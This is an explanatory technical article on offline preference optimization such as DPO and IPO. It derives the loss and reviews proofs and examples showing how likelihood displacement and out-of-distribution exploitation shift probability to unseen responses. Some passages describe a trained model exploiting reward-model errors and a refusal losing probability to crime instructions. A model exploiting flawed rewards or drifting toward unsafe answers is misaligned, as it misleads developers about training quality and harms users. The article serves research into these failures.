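# Out-of-distribution exploitation and likelihood displacement in offline preference optimization

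## How preference training works and what can go wrong

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. The model can already write fluently and follow instructions, and its developers use comparisons between responses to make better responses more frequent. In offline preference optimization, the developers collect a fixed set of response pairs beforehand, and the model generates nothing during training. The best-known offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is simple and takes little compute, but it can fail in two related ways. In likelihood displacement, the preferred responses become less probable while the training loss improves. In out-of-distribution exploitation, the loss or a learned reward improves because probability moves to responses the data does not cover. The responses that gain probability are sometimes harmless rewordings and sometimes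 unsafe.

Most of the founding experiments date from 2024 and used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but more recent work still treats likelihood displacement as a problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) describes it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) counts it among DPO's core issues and adds that its exact practical effect is not well known. The book also advises most practitioners to start with this family of methods, so the failures concern a widely used technique.

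### From a language model to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A neural network turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. A matrix converts that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities:

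$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before the *k*-th. The product of the token probabilities is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so researchers use its logarithm. A log probability of −250 is not unusual for a chat reply. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so if some responses lose probability, others must gain it.

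Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good responses and train the model to make them more likely. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model and uses a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far the model has changed. When no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the preference data, so those responses are already more likely when preference training begins.

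A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. In the original recipe, the fine-tuned model generates two responses and a person picks the better one. Much of the data is now synthetic. Lambert's examples include Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, whose developers took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and dispreferred ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model being trained might not produce either response in such a pair. Data sampled from that model, or from a version close to it, is called on-policy. A response to a training prompt is unseen if the response appears in no pair, and almost all possible responses to any prompt are unseen.

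To get from choices to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward *r* and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities, and DPO relies on this.

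The Bradley-Terry assumption restricts which preferences can be modeled. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, for any three responses A, B and C, the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. People who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A violate this condition, but people with a consistent ranking can violate it too. A larger network does not fix the mismatch. This source of error is separate from out-of-distribution exploitation and likelihood displacement, which can both occur even when the model of preferences is correct.

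### The objective, and how online methods pursue it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preferences to pursue the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the trained model π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and weighted by the coefficient β. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

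Nobody observes the true reward, so the classical method first trains a reward model, a second network that scores each response, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the preference pairs. The next stage is reinforcement learning, traditionally with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model in training generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty at each token. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect at each point, and the difference between outcome and prediction is the token's advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far a single update can go. The model then generates a new batch of responses, and the process repeats.

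Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Some later recipes, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty and replace the reward model with a rule-based check of the answer.

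PPO and GRPO are online methods, which learn from responses the model generates during training. If a previously unseen response becomes much more likely, the model will soon generate it and it will receive a score. That score may be wrong, and training on wrong scores leads to overoptimization, in which true quality falls as training further optimizes an imperfect objective. Offline training uses only stored pairs, so such a response receives no score.

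### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the sampling. The derivation of Rafailov and colleagues takes five steps.

First, write out the KL term. Both parts of the objective are then averages over the trained model's responses, and dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

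Second, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimize now equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, the optimum is $\pi^*$. Under this closed-form solution, with $\beta$ at 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Any response with probability zero under the reference model also has probability zero under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

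Third, solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The fourth step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. This makes the method practical, because computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response.

Fifth, put the model in training in the place of π* and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

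$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A response's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but computes the reward from the language model's own probabilities.

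$Z(x)$ was the only term in the reward formula that involved unseen responses, so once it cancels, each pair's loss depends on only two responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss rewards a larger relative margin (the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one) but does not directly constrain the absolute probabilities or where the rest of the probability goes. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum given complete data and a correct preference model, but with a finite set of pairs the DPO loss generally has many minimizers, which can differ greatly on unseen responses.

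The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does. For one pair, the update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses' log probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. The factor in front is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Inside the brackets, the first term pushes the preferred response up and the second, the negative gradient, pushes the dispreferred one down. One might expect the preferred response to rise as a result. It often does not, because both pushes act on the same parameters, and when the two responses are similar the downward push can carry the preferred one with it.

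A second offline method, identity preference optimization (IPO), came out of a different worry. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a response that people always prefer to its rival. Bradley-Terry can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal model gives the rival probability zero, however large β is. A small dataset makes the situation common. A preference that holds 80% of the time can easily look unanimous when only a few labels exist. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a finite target, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in one line for a single pair:

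$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter τ plays the role of β. The finite target keeps the gap from growing indefinitely, but the loss still depends only on the gap, so IPO constrains the absolute probabilities no more than DPO does.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the difference between its two directions bears on what an offline method can control:

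$$\text{reverse:}\quad \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \qquad\quad \text{forward:}\quad \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

Reverse and forward KL are both weighted averages over all possible responses. Reverse KL uses the trained model's probabilities as weights, and forward KL uses the reference model's. The RLHF objective uses reverse KL, which is also what "KL distance" means when no direction is given. Reverse KL becomes large when the trained model favors responses that the reference model almost never gives, while forward KL becomes large when the trained model abandons responses that the reference model gives often. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data* that reverse KL is an average over the trained model's own responses,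 so measuring or controlling it requires fresh samples from that model. For forward KL, stored samples from the reference model are enough.

DPO therefore inherits β from a reverse-KL penalty without ever computing that penalty. In the DPO loss β only scales the log ratios of the two stored responses. How well those ratios stand in for the real distance depends on coverage, meaning how well the training responses cover the responses that a trained model might give. (KL distance has limits of its own as a predictor of quality, even where one can measure it.)

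Forward KL also gives a reason to expect some fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) considered the common case in which the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Those responses are then roughly samples from the reference model, so the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them is approximately minus the forward KL. This average starts at zero and can only fall from there as the model moves away from its reference. They concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and may even be necessary for improvement. The approximation is only as good as the match between the preferred responses and the reference model's own output, and it does not show which responses become more likely.

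### Likelihood displacement

The loss can improve even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Consider a single prompt with one pair of responses and β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues. The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.40, the dispreferred one 0.30, and all other responses together 0.30. The trained model starts out equal to the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the preferred response to 0.20 and the dispreferred one to 0.01, which raises the total for all other responses to 0.79. The loss falls to about 0.567, although the preferred response is now half as likely as before.

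The log ratio of the preferred response is log(0.20/0.40) = −0.693, and that of the dispreferred response is log(0.01/0.30) = −3.401. The difference is 2.708. Multiplying by β gives 0.271, σ(0.271) is 0.567, and the loss is −log 0.567, which is also 0.567. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.567 even though the preferred response is now half as likely.

The last column of the table shows a different outcome with exactly the same loss. Here the preferred response gains the probability that the dispreferred one loses, and the probabilities of the other responses don't change.

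| | Before training | Displacement | Same loss, no displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.667 |
| Dispreferred response | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| All other responses | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| KL distance, counting all others as one outcome | 0 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

After training, the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the dispreferred one in both cases, and the loss for this pair depends only on that ratio. The RLHF objective would differ between the two cases because the KL distances differ and the average rewards would too. In the first case, 79% of the responses would come from outside the pair, and each would receive its own score.

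Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave likelihood displacement its name and a definition in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. For a single pair, it occurs when the log probability of the preferred response falls. Lambert calls it preference displacement, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for something stronger, DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to zero.

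Displacement can be harmless. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the one that loses it, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime and the preferred response is "I can't help with that." If probability moves from that response to "Sorry, I can't assist," the model still refuses. If it moves to a set of instructions, the model becomes more likely to help with the crime, which training was meant to prevent. The loss can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what the model now generates.

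The log probability of preferred responses can fall a long way in a real run. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, through DPO on 100 pairs of chat responses. The average log probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 at the first pass over the data to −280.5 at the hundredth and −308.3 at the thousandth. Over the same thousand passes, the average for the dispreferred responses fell faster, from −258.9 to −436.9, which widened the gap from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far beyond normal practice, so the size of the effect is no guide to ordinary training.

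### What "out of distribution" can mean

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair and found that it declined gradually during DPO. Responses outside the pair must have gained what those two lost. This out-of-distribution exploitation can happen without likelihood displacement. If the preferred response in the example had risen to 0.45 while the dispreferred one fell to 0.01, unseen responses would still have gone from 0.30 to 0.54. Most of the freed probability would have gone to text that nobody had compared, but there would have been no displacement because the preferred response also gained. Writers also use "out of distribution" for at least three different things.

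In most arguments about DPO, "out-of-distribution" means **absent from the preference pairs**, or "unseen." Unseen responses include gibberish, but also close paraphrases of the preferred response and sensible answers that nobody happened to collect, so a response's absence from the pairs doesn't indicate how good it is.

**Nearly impossible under the reference model.** *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example of three responses, one of which has probability zero under the reference model. DPO can move probability to that response without increasing its loss, while the exact solution of the RLHF objective cannot, because the KL penalty would be infinite. A real model with a softmax output never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is large but finite.

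In online training, PPO repeatedly uses the reward model to score newly generated responses. When these are unlike the reward model's training data, poor responses may get high scores. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is learned from the same kind of limited comparisons and is just as unreliable outside them. Xu and colleagues observed such errors in both.

A single response can be out of distribution in one sense but not the others. In the earlier example of a request for help with a crime, suppose that both responses in the pair are refusals. A reply with full instructions is absent from the pairs for that prompt, but it may still be fairly likely under a reference model with weak safety training, in which case a KL penalty does little to hold it back. A reward model trained on many harmful replies to other prompts may also score it correctly, so online training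 would push its probability down, while DPO applies no direct pressure to it. A string of random characters is out of distribution in all three senses, and the KL penalty alone would keep it rare.

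## Proofs that the offline loss leaves unseen responses unconstrained

The DPO loss for a preference pair depends on the probabilities of only two responses. Several groups have worked out what this implies for the loss's minimizers, the models that make it as low as possible. Most of their proofs treat a model as a list of probabilities, one per response, which training can set to any values that sum to one. In practice, it also matters that gradient descent reaches only some minimizers and that a neural network's shared parameters tie the probabilities of different responses together. These proofs leave out both effects and address only whether the data and the loss alone determine how likely an unseen response will be.

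### Every PPO solution minimizes the DPO loss, but not the reverse

Xu and colleagues proved that, for the same preference dataset, every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, but some DPO solutions are not PPO solutions (Theorem 4.1). Here, a PPO solution is a model that maximizes the RLHF objective under a reward model fitted to the dataset. A real PPO run only approximates this maximum. A DPO solution is a model that minimizes the DPO loss on the dataset.

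The first half of the proof shows that PPO solutions are also DPO solutions. A model's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so it cannot be below the lowest reward-model loss. If a reward *r* minimizes the reward-model loss, the corresponding PPO solution is proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β), and its implicit reward equals *r* up to a constant that cancels within each pair. Its DPO loss therefore has the lowest possible value. So if a PPO solution exploits an error in its reward model, the same bad model is also a DPO solution.

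Proving the second half requires only one DPO solution that PPO rules out. The example has three responses, no prompt, and a single pair in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write *a* and *b* for the trained model's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference model gives both responses the same probability, so its terms cancel and the DPO loss is

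$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss is zero whenever *b* = 0, for any positive *a*. A model that assigns $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9 therefore has the same loss as one that always produces $y_1$, whether $y_3$ is a good answer, gibberish or dangerous advice. The PPO solution cannot include $y_3$, because the reference model assigns it zero probability.

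### The null-space argument

In their 2024 paper on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues made a more general argument with linear algebra. Build a matrix *Q* with one column for every possible combination of prompt and response and one row for every comparison in the dataset. Each row $q_i$ has +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the dispreferred response and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

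$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_{i} g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top (\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where log π is the vector of all log probabilities. Setting $g(t) = -\log\sigma(t)$ gives DPO, and a squared function gives IPO. The trained model enters the loss only through the product *Q* log π, so adding any vector *v* with *Qv* = 0 to log π leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null space of *Q*. A real dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so the null space is enormous.

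Their example again has three responses, but the dataset now contains two contradictory pairs: one annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. The matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its null space consists of all vectors of the form (*c*, *c*, *d*). Suppose the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, and let *m* be β times the log of the trained model's ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$. The loss summed over both pairs is $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})$, which has its minimum of about 1.386 at *m* = 0. Every model that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal, positive probabilities therefore minimizes the loss. One such model is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and another is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The loss has the same value at (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) for any small positive ε, so the model can come as close as it likes to (0, 0, 1). At exactly (0, 0, 1)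 the loss is undefined, because it contains log 0 − log 0, but the limit is the same minimum.

The general proposition requires that some nonzero vector in the null space involve only responses that appear in the data, and that every prompt have at least one unseen response. The proof takes a minimizer and adds a null-space vector that lowers the log probability of some seen response. It then adjusts the probabilities of the unseen responses so that the total is one again. This gives infinitely many minimizers that place weight on unseen responses.

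The condition on the null space always holds for paired data. Lowering the log probability of every seen response to a prompt by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, so this uniform shift is always in the null space. Rafailov and colleagues regard this condition as the harder one to meet and offer contradictory preferences as a way to meet it, but what those preferences add is a minimum at a finite margin. With only one pair, as in Xu and colleagues' example, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no model with positive probabilities attains the minimum.

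Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the uniform shift in terms of probabilities in a lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Starting from any minimizer of the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses that the data covers by the same positive factor and distribute the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. The new model is also a minimizer, as long as its probabilities still sum to one. The factor can be arbitrarily close to zero.

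This freedom disappears when the data covers every response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum exists and is unique when both the sampling distribution and the reference model give every response a positive probability. With no unseen responses to offset it, a uniform shift would then stop the probabilities from summing to one. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no dataset comes close to covering them all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyzes the minimizer and concludes that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different models, depending on how the data was sampled.

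### How much coverage each method needs

Having many minimizers would be harmless if all of them were good. Song and colleagues therefore asked how a DPO solution scores on the RLHF objective, *J*, under the true reward. They assumed that the pairs are samples from the reference model and that the true reward lies between −*R* and *R*. They then compared two conditions on coverage:

- **Global coverage.** For every possible model π, the ratio π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*) stays below some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.
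- **Coverage within a KL ball.** The ratio stays below a constant $C_{\varepsilon}$, but only for models whose KL distance from the reference model is at most ε.

They also assumed that DPO had succeeded on its own data, meaning that the mean squared difference between the implicit reward (including its normalizing constant) and the true reward, taken over the reference model's responses, is at most a small number $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. This assumption is generous, since the DPO loss controls only differences between rewards.

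Even so, if global coverage fails, some model meets the accuracy assumption and has *J* = −∞. The construction uses three responses, of which the reference model gives only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The optimal model π\* gives $y_3$ a probability of zero. Now let the implicit reward be too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, which the assumption allows. Their probabilities shrink by a common factor, and $y_3$ gets the remainder:

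$$\pi(y_i) = \pi^*(y_i)\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta} \quad (i = 1, 2), \qquad \pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$$

The KL distance is infinite because the trained model sometimes gives a response that the reference model never gives. With β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. The probability ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$ matches the optimal model's, so the DPO loss is identical. Song and colleagues proved a similar result for IPO, where even a model that exactly minimizes the expected loss is constrained only in its ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$ and can have infinite KL distance.

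The positive results are bounds on how far each method can fall short of the optimum:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big) \;\text{ with }\; \varepsilon = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the average squared error of the explicit reward model, and *R*′ is a limit on the size of its scores. Both proofs start from a reward error that is small on average over the reference model's responses, but the error that matters for *J* is on the responses that the trained and optimal models give. If those models make some response *C* times as likely as the reference model does, an error there can count up to *C* times as much. DPO needs the bound on *C* for every possible model, because nothing in its loss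 keeps the trained model close to the reference. An online RLHF solution needs it only within a KL ball, because its KL distance cannot exceed 2*R*′/β. This limit holds because the log ratio between the trained and reference models is the learned reward divided by β, minus a normalizing constant that is at least the reference model's average reward divided by β. The KL distance is therefore at most the difference between the trained and reference models' average learned rewards, divided by β, and each average lies between −*R*′ and *R*′.

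Global coverage is thus necessary and sufficient for a guarantee on DPO, while coverage within the KL ball is sufficient for online RL. Song and colleagues leave open whether less coverage would also suffice for online RL. They also note that a finite KL distance can allow an exponentially large ratio for an individual response, so the guarantee for online RL may be weak in practice.

### Do the results need infinite rewards or zero probabilities?

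Song and colleagues objected that, in the example of Xu and colleagues, the certain preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ requires an infinite difference in reward, and the implicit reward can be arbitrarily wrong on the unseen response. An unbounded reward is unnatural, and someone could reasonably suspect that it causes the strange solution.

It does not. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, replaced certain preferences with soft labels, which treat the recorded preference as holding with probability 1 − ε, for some ε below one half. The best margin is then finite, and a model minimizes the loss for a pair when

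$$\pi(y^+) = \eta\,\pi(y^-), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}$$

This is one equation with two unknown probabilities. Suppose ε = 1/11, β = 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, which makes η equal to 20. The equation holds if training raises the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.02, but also if it lowers them to 0.002 and 0.0001. The preferred response can rise no further than about 0.95, since the two probabilities cannot sum to more than one, but both can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Asadi and colleagues add that ordinary DPO behaves similarly when developers stop training early, since the margin is then finite as well.

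The other doubtful ingredient is a response with a reference probability of exactly zero. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that Xu and colleagues are wrong about such responses. In their simplified model of training, the change in a response's probability during a pass over the data is

$$\Delta\pi(y) = \gamma\,\pi(y)\Big(w_y - \sum_j w_j\,\pi(y_j)\Big)$$

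where γ is a step size and $w_y$ collects the upward and downward pushes that *y* receives from its own comparisons. The whole expression is proportional to π(*y*). An unseen response that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and DPO training can't reach the solution (0.1, 0, 0.9).

The objection is correct about training but doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the set of minimizers. The model (0.1, 0, 0.9) still has the lowest possible loss, whether or not gradient descent can find it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, make the more accurate criticism that Xu and colleagues analyzed the endpoint of optimization but not the path to it. The objection is also weak for real language models, because their softmax output gives every response a positive probability. In the formula of Ma and colleagues, an unseen response has $w_y = 0$, so its probability grows whenever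 the sum is negative. The probabilities of all unseen responses then grow by the same proportion, and one that starts at $10^{-12}$ would have to grow enormously before anyone noticed it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a version in which every reference probability lies strictly between zero and one. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own free parameter. A model then approaches the minimum of the DPO loss exactly when the total probability of all dispreferred responses goes to zero while every preferred response keeps some positive probability. That positive probability can be tiny, so nearly all of the probability can go to unseen responses. According to Fisch and colleagues, β can limit how quickly training approaches such a solution but cannot change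 the solution itself. They consider the assumptions fairly realistic, since most datasets have one or a few annotations per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

| Argument | Needs a reference probability of zero? | Needs an infinite reward difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, three responses | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues, infinite KL distance | Yes | No |
| Fisch and colleagues, disjoint pairs | No | Yes |
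| Rafailov and colleagues, contradictory pairs | No | No |
| Asadi and colleagues, soft labels | No | No |

The central claim, that the loss does not determine how much probability unseen responses get, therefore needs neither assumption. The infinite KL distance, however, requires the reference model to give $y_3$ zero probability. If the reference model in the construction of Song and colleagues gave $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-12}$, the 9.5% of probability that moves to $y_3$ would contribute only about 2.4 to the KL distance. Global coverage would also hold, since it requires only that every reference probability be positive. But its constant would be at least $10^{12}$, and about $10^{108}$ for a response with a log probability of −250, which is too large for the DPO guarantee to be useful.

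Song and colleagues also have a result on forward KL that applies even when the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Suppose that the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.0001. If the implicit reward is too high by 10 for that response and correct for all others, the average squared error is only 0.01, yet the trained model gives that response almost every time, and the forward KL is above 80.

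### What an explicit reward model changes

Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both acknowledge that an explicit reward model is trained on the same comparisons, and that its loss doesn't constrain unseen responses either. If every reference probability is positive and the reward model can assign any score to any response, every DPO solution is also a PPO solution, and the distinction in Theorem 4.1 disappears. This is because the DPO solution's implicit reward minimizes the reward-model loss, and maximizing the RLHF objective with that reward gives back the same model.

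A small change to the three-response example shows how easily this can happen. Let the reference probabilities be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, with β = 0.1. If the reward model gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ scores of −0.15, −1.30 and 0.22, it ranks the recorded pair correctly and rates the unseen $y_3$ slightly above $y_1$. The PPO solution then assigns probability of about 0.1 to $y_1$, almost 0 to $y_2$ and about 0.9 to $y_3$. Even with the KL penalty fully applied, an overestimate of 0.37 is enough to move most of the probability to $y_3$.

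The reference probability of the unseen response still matters online. If it were $10^{-12}$ instead of 0.10, the reward model would have to rate $y_3$ about 2.9 above $y_1$ to produce the same outcome. The DPO loss would not change, because it does not include the reference probability of $y_3$.

The separation that Song and colleagues proved therefore depends mostly on limits on the reward model's scores. They concede that online RLHF fails on their counterexample if the learned reward for $y_3$ is unbounded. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no comparable natural limit. When scores stay between −*R*′ and *R*′, no response can become more than exp(2*R*′/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With *R*′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 500 million, so a group of responses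 with a combined reference probability of $10^{-12}$ stays below a probability of 0.0005. With *R*′ = 5, the factor is about $10^{43}$ and gives almost no protection. The limit also does little to prevent bad responses that the reference model already gives fairly often.

According to Fisch and colleagues, an explicit reward model also helps because its scores are finite, so training a language model to match them avoids solutions in which dispreferred responses have zero probability. They also proved that matching reward differences recovers the RLHF optimum without online sampling if the true reward is known and the training pairs cover all possible responses. In these proofs, DPO lacks information about unseen responses, which wider data or a reward model that generalizes well could provide.

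A neural network may also generalize from seen responses to unseen ones. If each response had its own parameter, as in the tabular proofs, comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would give no information about $y_3$. In a network, the same parameters determine all three probabilities, so many of the changes that the null-space argument allows may be impossible. Song and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which a response's score is a linear function of a few known features. If the responses in a dataset vary enough in those features, the dataset can also determine the scores of responses it doesn't contain. DPO can then even raise the probability of a good unseen response, although shared parameters can also raise the probability of a bad one.

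## Why gradient updates lower the preferred response

The DPO loss allows the preferred response to become less likely, but shared parameters, which the tabular proofs leave out, explain why training makes it less likely. Because the two responses share parameters, the part of the gradient update that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response can also lower that of the preferred response, by more than the rest of the update raises it.

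### When the two gradients overlap

As before, $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$. To a first approximation, each response's log probability changes in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with that direction:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \propto \langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2$$

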